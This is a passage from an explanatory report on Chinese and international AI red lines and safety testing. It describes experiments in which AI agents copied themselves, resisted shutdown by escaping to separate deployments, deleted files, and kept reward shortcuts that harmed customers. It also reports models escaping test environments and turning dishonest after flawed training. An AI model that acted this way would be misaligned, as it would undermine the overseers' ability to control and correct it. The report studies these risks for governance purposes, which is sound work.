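| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | An ability |

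Whether a red line covers abilities or conduct affects how it can be enforced. A model that can copy itself crosses the first line even if it has never done so, and a laboratory can test for that ability before release, whereas a model crosses the second line only by acting. The line on deception protects the others because regulators who rely on tests need to know that a model isn't hiding what it can do.

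The first red line requires both human approval and human assistance. Suppose a model asks permission to copy itself to a second server, an engineer agrees, and the model then does all the work. On the natural reading, the model has still crossed the line, because the engineer approved the copy but didn't assist with it. The phrase "without approval and assistance" could also describe only a model that has neither, but the signatories probably meant the stricter version, because otherwise they had little reason to add "assistance". They didn't say how much help counts as assistance, and if one click is enough, requiring it adds almost nothing to requiring approval.

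The word "improve" is also hard to apply. AI companies already use their models to write code for later models, while people set the goals and approve the results. This seems to satisfy both parts of the condition, but the human share of the work can shrink gradually, and the signatories didn't specify when it becomes too small.

To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to immediately start national registers of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A government could then see which advanced models existed within its borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt requirements aligned across countries, and a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. Multilateral institutions with enforcement powers would govern the development of AI as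 capable as people. Developers would have to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines, for example through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Restricting market access is the boldest of these proposals and the least developed. The signatories did not name an auditor, and any country that closed its market to China or the United States would face serious consequences. Registration is much easier to introduce because a government can begin with its own companies.

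On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose project organised the meeting, reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them or report any promise from them (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

### Venice and Shanghai: proof and verification

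The red lines left open how a regulator would know that a model was getting close to one. The third dialogue, in Venice in early September 2024, was mostly about that question. Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed again, joined by Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mainly proposes a "safety assurance framework" built around early-warning thresholds. A model reaches a threshold when its abilities suggest that it may soon cross a red line. For replication, this might happen when a model can rent a server and transfer its files but fails to start the new copy. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model passed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design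 is safe. Independent auditors would check the case, and governments could forbid further training or release until outside experts approved it.

The checks would continue after a model's release. Authorities would monitor how models behave, collect incidents in a central database and require reports on the use of AI in critical systems. Automatic checks would shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions that its safety case did not cover. Only the reports on critical systems would show a government where AI was running physical equipment such as a power grid, and the signatories wrote nothing about robots.

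They also proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. At first it would ensure that states adopted minimum measures for model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are agreed danger signs that trigger a response. Later it could set standards for verifying that states enforced the assurance framework at home, with market access again depending on compliance. The signatories wanted governments to fund research into verification methods, including software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips.

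The signatories acknowledged that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and that researchers had not yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI. Without that science, a developer could not write a convincing quantitative safety case. If governments had applied the rule strictly in 2024, it would therefore have worked as a pause for any model above the thresholds.

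The idea of warning thresholds may have come partly from China. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow warning lines along with red ones at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) two months before the Venice meeting. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for developers that included both yellow and red lines, some of them for self-replication.

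The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before that year's WAIC. In earlier statements, the signatories had described loss of control mainly as a future danger. This time they wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They demanded that developers guarantee safety through rigorous evaluations, attempts to break their own models, and monitoring before and after release. According to an article on the Chinese web portal NetEase, the evaluations before release would include third-party assessments. The signatories also demanded that states agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate the standards, and called for investment in "safe-by-design" systems, which developers make safe from the start rather than correct later.

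Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, describes the red lines in it as behavioural, and IDAIS describes them as limits on actions that AI must never take. This is a change from the Beijing statement, in which three of the five red lines limited what a system was able to do. The change may be necessary, because general ability with computers gives a model many of the skills it needs to copy itself, and a developer cannot easily remove those skills. However, a ban on actions gives less warning, because inspectors can find an ability in a test but may learn about an action only after the model has taken it.

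The Chinese signatories in Shanghai were closer to the state's technical bodies. They included two staff from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that evaluates AI models and helps write standards. Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI start-up Stepfun, signed, as did Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who has tested whether models can copy themselves. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed again. The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

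### London and the turn to misuse

The fifth dialogue, held in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on people who use AI as a weapon. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. According to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories expected criminals and terrorists with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly.

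The signatories asked states, "the US and China in particular", to recognise this as a common threat and commit to preventing it. They said each leading AI country should be able to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities itself. Models above an agreed threshold of cyber ability should be tested before release, and delayed if necessary, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. Developers should check the identity of users of the most capable systems, and governments should coordinate on compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which is close to TC260's remedy, but said this would not be a lasting solution by itself.

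The London text doesn't use the words "red line" and mentions loss of control only in its closing lines, among the later dangers for which cyberattacks should be a warning. This weakens the case that Chinese and Western scientists are moving step by step towards a ban on replication. But this is limited evidence, because the signatories believed that damage from cyberattacks was imminent, and the United States and China can agree to stop terrorists without first agreeing on whether AI might develop aims of its own. Testing before release and delaying dangerous models would also help against a runaway system, but identity checks would not, since the model itself would be the attacker.

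In one respect, the London statement also dealt with the physical world more than the other four did. Its signatories listed hospitals, water supplies, electrical grids and air traffic control as targets. In these examples, however, a human orders the attack and the machines are its targets.

### Does the replication line cover a robot factory?

The Beijing signatories extended the ban on replication beyond exact copies to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The obvious case is a model that trains its own successor, but the wording is not limited to software and also covers some machines.

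A robot would cross the line if it assembled a second robot, installed its own control software on it and switched it on without human approval or help, because the second robot would be a new AI system of similar ability. By the stricter reading, merely being able to do this would cross the line.

Small changes to the example would change the result. If a technician installs the software after approving the work, a human has assisted. If the robot builds simple carts and mechanical arms, these are not of "similar or greater abilities". And if a single model in a data centre controls the new robot along with a thousand others, there may be no new AI system at all. This last case is the most worrying, since an AI system would need many machines to operate without people, but a single model might control them all. The signatories' rule applies to AI systems rather than the machines they control,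 so such a model could add machines indefinitely without making a copy of itself.

A factory run by agents is harder to judge. One agent orders the materials, another schedules the machines, and others check quality and arrange shipping. If the finished products are robots with capable AI inside, the factory as a whole creates new AI systems, but no single agent does. A regulator would have to decide whether the "AI system" in the red line is the agent or the whole factory. If the factory makes chips or servers, that decision would still not settle whether it crosses the red line, because an empty server can run an AI system but is not one itself.

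The factory's owner would also say that people had approved everything, since a board of directors signed off on the plant and engineers installed the first machines. The statement does not specify whether approval lasts for one robot, one production run or the life of the factory. Under the loosest reading, a single decision could authorise machines that go on making machines for years. The requirement for human assistance is more useful here than the requirement for approval, because it would keep people involved in the work. If a regulator required human assistance for each new generation of machines, the factory could not continue without people.

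The red line on replication and improvement does not cover maintenance. A robot that replaces a worn part in a server hall, delivers fuel or keeps a power station running is not copying or improving anything. An AI system could therefore stop depending on human labour in most respects without breaking the ban on replication.

The signatories were almost certainly thinking about software. They wrote of "digital intelligence" approaching human intelligence, and their enforcement scheme registers models and training runs. Registration would let a government learn that a company had trained a large model to control robots, but not how many robots the model had built. The wording could cover some physical replication, but governments would need a different kind of inspection to enforce it in those cases.

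### Power in the physical world

The red line on power seeking is broader, since an AI system can increase its power through machines as easily as through money or computers. A model would clearly cross it by taking over a fleet of warehouse robots without permission so that nobody could switch it off, or by doing the same with a port's cranes or a city's electricity. Unlike the replication line, this one applies even if the machines are not intelligent and nothing new has been built.

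The word "unduly" makes the red line on AI systems increasing their own power difficult to apply. A logistics company might give its AI system fifty robots this year and five hundred next year because the first fifty saved money. The system's power has grown tenfold, but the company's managers decided on each increase, and none of them looks undue. The red line restricts what AI systems do, so it does not cover power that people willingly give them. It also applies only to the system's own power, so it would not restrain a model that runs a large robot force on the orders of a company or a government.

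The Oxford signatories identified part of this problem when they warned that even AI systems that do what their designers want could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Beijing signatories did not make that warning a red line. Zeng Yi signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. In a paper on red lines against existential risk, he, Guan and colleagues propose constraints on both advanced AI and the "related AI actors", which would at least cover the people who give the orders.

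### Two later calls

Several of the same people have signed appeals outside the dialogues. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan as signatories, along with organisations including BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Z.ai signed as a company, going further than in Beijing, where only its chief executive had signed.

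The call does not mention robots or other machines. The closest it comes is a remark that AI systems are receiving more autonomy to act and make decisions "in the world". The campaign's organisers give examples of possible red lines, including bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control and on AI that nobody can immediately shut down. But they stress that the campaign endorses no particular line, so Chinese signatories did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons by signing the call.

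One of the organisers' examples restates the Beijing rule on replication but leaves out the requirement for human assistance. It would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and the organisers credit it to Chinese and American scientists. Under this wording, the owner's permission would be enough for the robot factory, and people would no longer need to take part.

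Later discussions have moved somewhat closer to physical systems. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report by The Future Society, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, has separate sections on loss of control, autonomous weapons and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The last section includes machines that work properly but still leave people with too little control. Experts discussed autonomous control of infrastructure at a follow-up meeting, but that does not mean the Chinese signatories of the call endorsed its inclusion.

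The second appeal, from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, is shorter and more drastic. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, lists among the signatories Yao and Peng Zhang, an AI company executive who is apparently the head of Zhipu who had signed in Beijing. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory.

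This statement doesn't mention physical systems either. The accompanying note defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban on superintelligence might prevent the most capable runaway system from existing, whatever machines it would have used. But it wouldn't stop a fleet of moderately intelligent robots that could mine, build and repair without people, because none of the robots would need to outthink a human.

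### What the signatures are worth

Signing these texts commits a company to very little. Concordia AI pointed out that the Beijing statement has no binding requirements, so Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measure there. Signatories' personal views can also be milder than the texts. Zhang Hongjiang signed calls in Oxford and Beijing for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but later in March 2024 spoke in favor of at least 10 or 15 percent.

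In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the original version of a set of voluntary safety commitments that CAICT promotes, and five more had joined by July 2025. Concordia AI found that the revised version calls for companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but does not define these risks. The revision also dropped the original's references to agents and embodied AI, for which TC260 later created separate risk classes.

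The dialogues keep returning to Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who have also signed both of the later appeals, but the signatories as a whole vary more. IDAIS lists 15 signatories from organisations in China for the Shanghai statement, eight of whom had not signed an earlier one. A more serious weakness is that nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or any company that makes robots appears on the lists for the first four dialogues.

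The Chinese signatories who appear repeatedly have good access to the government. Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan as an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying once helped run China's diplomacy. In an interview soon after the Beijing meeting, Xue argued that countries have "obvious common interests" in preventing loss of control, and that global safety rules for AI could resemble those for civil aviation. In his view, fear of disaster would justify common minimum standards, while each country could regulate ordinary uses in its own way. Concordia AI suggests that Chinese diplomats might be open to this approach, given Xue's standing in policy circles.

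Scientists' meetings with Chinese officials are weak evidence that the officials accept specific red lines, such as a rule against replication. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks based in Canada, signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, he met a member of the Politburo and a vice minister of science. The official accounts report general support for balancing development with safety, but according to Concordia AI, they don't specify which AI risks the participants discussed.

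### Did the scientists shape the Framework?

The wording of TC260's Framework suggests that the red lines might have influenced it. In March 2024 the scientists who signed the red lines in Beijing opposed AI that copies itself or seeks power, and in September TC260 named both dangers in clause 3.2.4(c) of the Framework. Both texts propose registering AI systems above a threshold, but neither gives a figure for it. Senior officials had seen the red lines by the time the Framework came out.

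At the time of the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know but, as a founder of the series, also has an interest in its success. Zhang does not name the Framework or any other Chinese text.

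TC260's clause matches the Beijing statement less closely in its details. It includes AI that acquires outside resources and becomes self-aware, neither of which is in the statement. It leaves out deception and the condition of human approval and assistance, the most distinctive parts of the scientists' text. Registration was also familiar to Chinese legal scholars. Only five days after the Beijing meeting, a group of them published a draft AI law that provided for registration of "critical" AI systems, including foundation models above an unspecified scale. TC260 could have taken all of this from sources other than the dialogues, since replication and power seeking were already commonly discussed as dangers in AI safety research.

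Any influence on version 1.0 of the Framework is therefore inferred from timing and similar wording, with support from one participant's general claim. It is plausible that the Beijing statement influenced it, but the Venice statement almost certainly did not, because the scientists finished their text on 8 September 2024 and TC260 released the Framework the next day. TC260 added deception to the Framework's list of technical flaws in version 3.0, fourteen months after the Shanghai dialogue had made it the main subject, but cited industry reports as its evidence.

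## Chinese tests for self-replication and other dangerous abilities

In March 2024, scientists in Beijing set a red line against AI that copies itself. That December, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two models had crossed it, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Anyone could download these models, and they were weaker than the flagship models of Google and OpenAI, which the two companies had recently rated at the lowest level of risk for self-replication.

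### Copying on command

The researchers connected each model to a program that let it type commands on a server, read the results and plan its next steps. They told the system to replicate itself on the same machine and left it to work. A trial succeeded only if a second system with the same functions was running separately from the original at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five.

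Neither system refused in any trial, so their developers may never have trained them to refuse. Some of the failures were clumsy mistakes, such as when one system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one running its own model.

Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of 32 systems, with ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine, which lacked some of the necessary software. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, with reported success rates as high as 70 percent. One of the eleven, which succeeded in three trials, used a model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to replicate more often.

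The team also tested Qwen2.5-72B in harder scenarios. In one, the researchers asked the system to keep its processes running through an upgrade, and a file on the machine contained a notice that the old version would be permanently shut down. The system copied itself to another machine without being told to replicate. In another scenario, the target machine had too little disk space, and the system deleted files there to make room. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but the paper describes individual successful runs and does not report how often they occurred.

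The experimenters removed most of the obstacles that a runaway system would face. They supplied the login details, a machine with a suitable chip, and a folder containing everything the system needed to copy. A system loose on the internet would have to find a powerful enough computer, pay for it or break into it, and then avoid detection for as long as it ran. The March paper itself lists an OpenAI test that involved a Bitcoin wallet and one by METR, an American evaluation group, that involved renting a server from Amazon. The Fudan systems didn't have to do such tasks, so their success doesn't contradict the American results as directly as the papers suggest.

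Pan and colleagues mostly used open-weight models because a copy of a closed one would still depend on its developer's servers and would stop when the developer switched them off. But anyone can already download an open-weight model, so one more copy adds little danger unless it's running somewhere nobody can reach. To replicate independently, a closed model would first have to get its own weights, the files that hold what it has learned, out of the company's computers, which the Fudan team didn't test.

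In the main trials, the researchers asked for every copy but didn't help the systems make any. The systems therefore crossed the Beijing red line on its stricter reading, which allows self-copying only with both human approval and human assistance, but not on a reading that requires only approval.

These results are out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts success on hour-long software tasks at over 40 percent, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023, and models have improved a great deal since the report. Today's best models could very likely do what Qwen2.5-72B did, but it is unclear how well they would do without being given login details and a machine already set up for them.

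### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tried to set out how developers should act on such findings. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 and revised in July 2026, is a voluntary guide for developers and separate from TC260's Framework. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model may be heading towards one. A model in the green zone, below the yellow line, can go on sale with ordinary precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs specific authorisation and stronger safeguards, such as checks on users' identities and filters on their requests. If a model is in the red zone, the developer restricts or suspends work on it.

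The laboratory's first test report covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put AI agents in the yellow zone for self-replication.

The experiment behind that verdict was subtler than Fudan's. The agents ran on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run services on many machines at once, and had to keep a service responsive as demand changed. Nobody told them to replicate. The testers watched whether an agent would launch more copies of itself, and how many. Within a family of models, the larger ones were riskier. But ability alone didn't determine the risk, since some very capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability made far more copies than the job needed. A shortage of computing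 resources restrained some models, but the threat of a shutdown could make them replicate again even when the instructions prohibited it.

A new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment centred on that threat. An automated process kept shrinking the agent's service to save resources, while the agent had instructions to keep the service available. Launching more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent had to work out that it needed a deployment separate from the one under threat.

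Of the 21 model configurations in the results, 18 launched a new copy in at least one trial, but only seven ever escaped to a separate deployment. The table shows selected results as percentages of trials.

| Model | Launched a copy | Escaped | Expanded beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
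| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-72B, the most successful model in Fudan's first study, never escaped in this one. It kept adding copies to the deployment that was being cut. Liu and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Flash the most alarming because it used far more resources than it needed and still usually failed to escape.

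I would be misleading to call any of this rebellion.

The agents were following their instructions, which told them to keep the service available. They had permission to create deployments, and a human engineer in that job might well have done the same. The danger is that an ordinary instruction to keep something running led them to resist a shutdown that another part of the system was carrying out.

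"Replication" also covers less here than in the Fudan studies. The laboratory defines it as copying a model's weights, code and software environment to other machines, but it doesn't have the weights of Claude or Gemini. Their copies can only have been new instances of an agent program that still called Anthropic's or Google's servers, so either company could have stopped all of its model's copies at once. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

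### Zones for models that nobody can recall

Much of the yellow-zone advice fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then run the model without going through the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the July 2026 version to open-weight models. The team came from Concordia AI and Z.ai, one of China's main developers of such models.

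They recommend setting lower thresholds for open-weight models and testing the most dangerous version that a skilled outsider could make, with the safety training removed. Developers can release a green-zone model in full, but they should first limit a yellow-zone model to vetted researchers or selected users and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Z.ai released its own GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners tested it in controlled settings before wider access began, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

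The guide leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The red lines it adopts do include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line should still not be released. But the reasoning is hard to reconcile with Fudan's choice of models. A copy of an open-weight model can run where no company can switch it off, which would help a runaway system whether or not anyone has yet seen this happen. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if evidence appears, but by then the weights would be public, and they themselves stress that no one can recall weights after release.

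### AI that changes itself

The February 2026 tests for "uncontrolled AI research" covered agents that change their own behaviour by saving memories and building tools. This is more modest than what the term suggests, a model that designs its own successor. Liu and colleagues found that most of the models developed harmful behaviour this way. An agent might learn from past jobs that a shortcut earned a good score and keep using it even though this harmed the customer, or it might reuse an unsafe tool it wrote earlier. Reminders to behave safely helped only a little.

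In one experiment, however, four models became harder to trick after they were given instructions that an AI agent had rewritten. The researchers had let agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that held their basic instructions. They gave the models one of these rewritten files and tested them with 30 hidden or deceptive instructions on web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, but by only one case in 30 for two of the other models. The agents may have learned caution from the forum, which had an unusual amount of discussion about security. An agent that read worse advice might change for the worse.

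A paper from April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, deals with the larger danger of AI agents that do much of the work of building new AI. Its Chinese and Western authors, among them Pan Xudong of the Fudan team, proposed four safeguards for developers:

- Understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems, even when agents do that work.
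- Detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
- Tell the home government quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research.
- Protect critical AI software from theft when automated research is producing new abilities quickly.

The requirement that humans understand the work makes the "human approval" in the Beijing red line more meaningful, because a manager's approval of a new model means little if the manager doesn't know what the agents changed. The proposal is not binding, and it would become harder to follow as agents took over more of the work, because the people who are supposed to understand it would have done less of it themselves.

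### Other abilities and the trend

The same February report found that training a model on data that was only 1 to 5 percent flawed could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. In cybersecurity exercises, models solved easy and moderately hard problems quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. In September, TC260 cited completed multi-step attack simulations, which suggests that models had since overcome that limit. In August 2026 an American security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government test environment, and models from American companies had been involved in similar breaches, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

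Concordia AI tracks such risks with an index for each area. In 2025, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest loss-of-control score of any model rose by 50 percent in a year, a larger increase than for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical dangers. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold. Part of that rise may reflect a change of method, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July.

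State-backed testers have begun to look at the same problem. In February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its AI safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. This matters more than another academic paper would because CAICT also helps write standards.

### Robots given dangerous orders

Researchers mostly test robot safety by giving a robot a harmful order and seeing whether it carries it out. A team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University created one widely used benchmark, SafeAgentBench, in 2024. It gives simulated household robots dangerous tasks. *RoboSafe* (2025) used SafeAgentBench to test a safety filter, counting how often the filter stopped a harmful order for the right reason and how often the robot completed the task anyway. The field is international, though, and the clearest results apply more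 to robots in general than to Chinese ones.

The most useful of these experiments, *HazardArena* (2026), used real hardware. It paired safe orders with dangerous ones that needed almost the same movements, such as two hand-overs, one of which was unacceptable because a baby was involved. It covered five families of such tasks, including mixing cleaning products and putting something into an electrical outlet, with 100 trials for each condition. A robot trained only on safe examples completed 46 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. It had learned the movements and applied them whether or not the result was dangerous. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut dangerous completions to 0.4 percent, and the robot did the safe tasks about as well as before.

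That result is encouraging, but the paper warns that a low completion rate does not prove the robot understood the danger. A robot can fail to complete a dangerous task because it dropped the object, and it can hurt someone before finishing.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested thirteen robot-control models with orders that would injure people directly or cause fires, electric shocks, water damage or falls. Ten model families produced an unsafe action every time. This figure is more dramatic but deserves less weight, because the test counted almost any movement as unsafe. Many such models also have no way to decline an order, so the result mainly shows that their developers never built one in.

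Chatbots often refuse harmful requests, but they do so less reliably when they control a robot. In an American study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models the same harmful requests as text and as orders to a two-armed robot. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests but only 18 to 25 percent of the orders in simulation. On a real robot, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the orders, though it had refused every request in text. A Chinese regulator that approved a model based on its text responses would therefore learn little about how it behaves when it controls a robot.

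A robot can also cause harm when its instructions are innocent. *SayDo* (2026) notes that the largest group of benchmarks puts the danger in the instruction itself, and it instead uses innocent instructions that do not mention the hazard. This is closer to daily life, where someone asks a robot to clear the table and forgets the lit candle. Tests with malicious instructions cover part of what TC260 means by hijacking, but not false sensor signals. All the figures above are for a single robot or control model, so they don't measure the risk TC260 fears, that one machine's fault will spread through a group.

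Neither these experiments nor the self-replication tests measured whether robots could repair themselves, keep a server hall running or build another robot. In the self-replication tests, the systems copied themselves onto computers that people had built and installed. An evaluator could start by giving a few robots a rack of servers with parts that wear out and counting the hours until a person has to step in.

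## How Chinese experts and state media argue about loss of control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Chinese newspapers denounced this as an attempt to hold China back. Most of the Chinese experts they quoted objected to who was asking and on what terms, but did not dispute that AI might escape human control. Several well-known Chinese scientists had been giving the same warning for years, and two days after Amodei's essay TC260 published its examples of models that had resisted shutdown. The newspapers and experts disagree mainly about how loss of control ranks among AI's dangers, and whether it justifies a slowdown led by Americans.

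### Reasons to expect trouble

Andrew Yao, who specialises in the theory of computation, said in an interview at WAIC in July 2025 that AI as capable as people was arriving faster than expected and that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can offer a similar proof that a large model will never deceive its users, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. A month earlier, Yao had said more bluntly, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people" (quoted by MIRI).

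Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humans had not given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. In a 2024 interview, Zeng suggested that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. The comparison doesn't assume hostility, since people destroy ants' nests without hostility when they dig foundations. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue Lan, on the same panel, was more concerned with institutions and called the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI fragmented.

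Yao and Zeng show that nobody can currently rule out loss of control. That is a good reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how likely loss of control is or when it might happen.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, described one way humans might lose control of AI. According to Concordia AI, he told the main forum at WAIC in July 2025 that AI was becoming "intent-driven", able to understand goals, make plans and work with other AI agents, and that it was showing some capacity to improve itself. Once AI ran its own training, he argued, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

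Zheng also warned that a company or country that rushes AI into use may gain a temporary strategic advantage, but that people will probably understand and supervise the systems less well. The American calls for a slowdown a year later were based on similar reasoning.

The speech attracted attention because Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. Zheng had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before, and safety took up one slide of the July speech. The warning about runaway self-improvement comes from that speech, so it isn't evidence that China's leaders heard the same warning in April. The Politburo did, however, take advice from a scientist who, three months later, considered the danger worth raising in front of a large audience.

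Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun discussed loss of control in commentaries on version 2.0 of the Framework. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports Hong's explanation that the new principle on loss of control must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang wrote that the Framework should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang also welcomed the move beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" (struggles over public opinion). This adds human survival to the state's older concerns without replacing them. Because both commentaries explain an official text, they give little idea of how likely Hong or Wang thinks a catastrophe is.

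### Dangers that officials rank higher

On 13 September 2026 the CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. The Straits Times cited it at the start of a report on how China is preparing for AI to escape human control. But Chen's six risks, which the financial site JRJ reprinted in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), do not include that one:

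1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-written posts to spread political rumours and threaten the political system.
2. AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code so well that cyberattacks become cheap and automatic.
3. Foreign spies gather secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak them by typing sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Some countries use export controls, closed models and control of standards to hold others back.
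5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain the law, partly because nobody knows who is responsible for them.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

For the second risk, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI fights AI, with serious consequences for China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen's worry about AI agents was that outsiders could take over the permissions of a popular open-source agent nicknamed "lobster". As one would expect from an intelligence chief, the adversaries in the article are foreign governments, spies and hostile groups.

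Chen's remedy was a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He did not call for slower progress. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen treats innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline.

Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, had given a broader list of risks, which 太原新闻网 reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang called for high vigilance about "extreme" loss of control, citing incidents at technology companies in which agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. The list ended with "technological hegemony", under which Wang accused unnamed countries of restricting exports and of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models.

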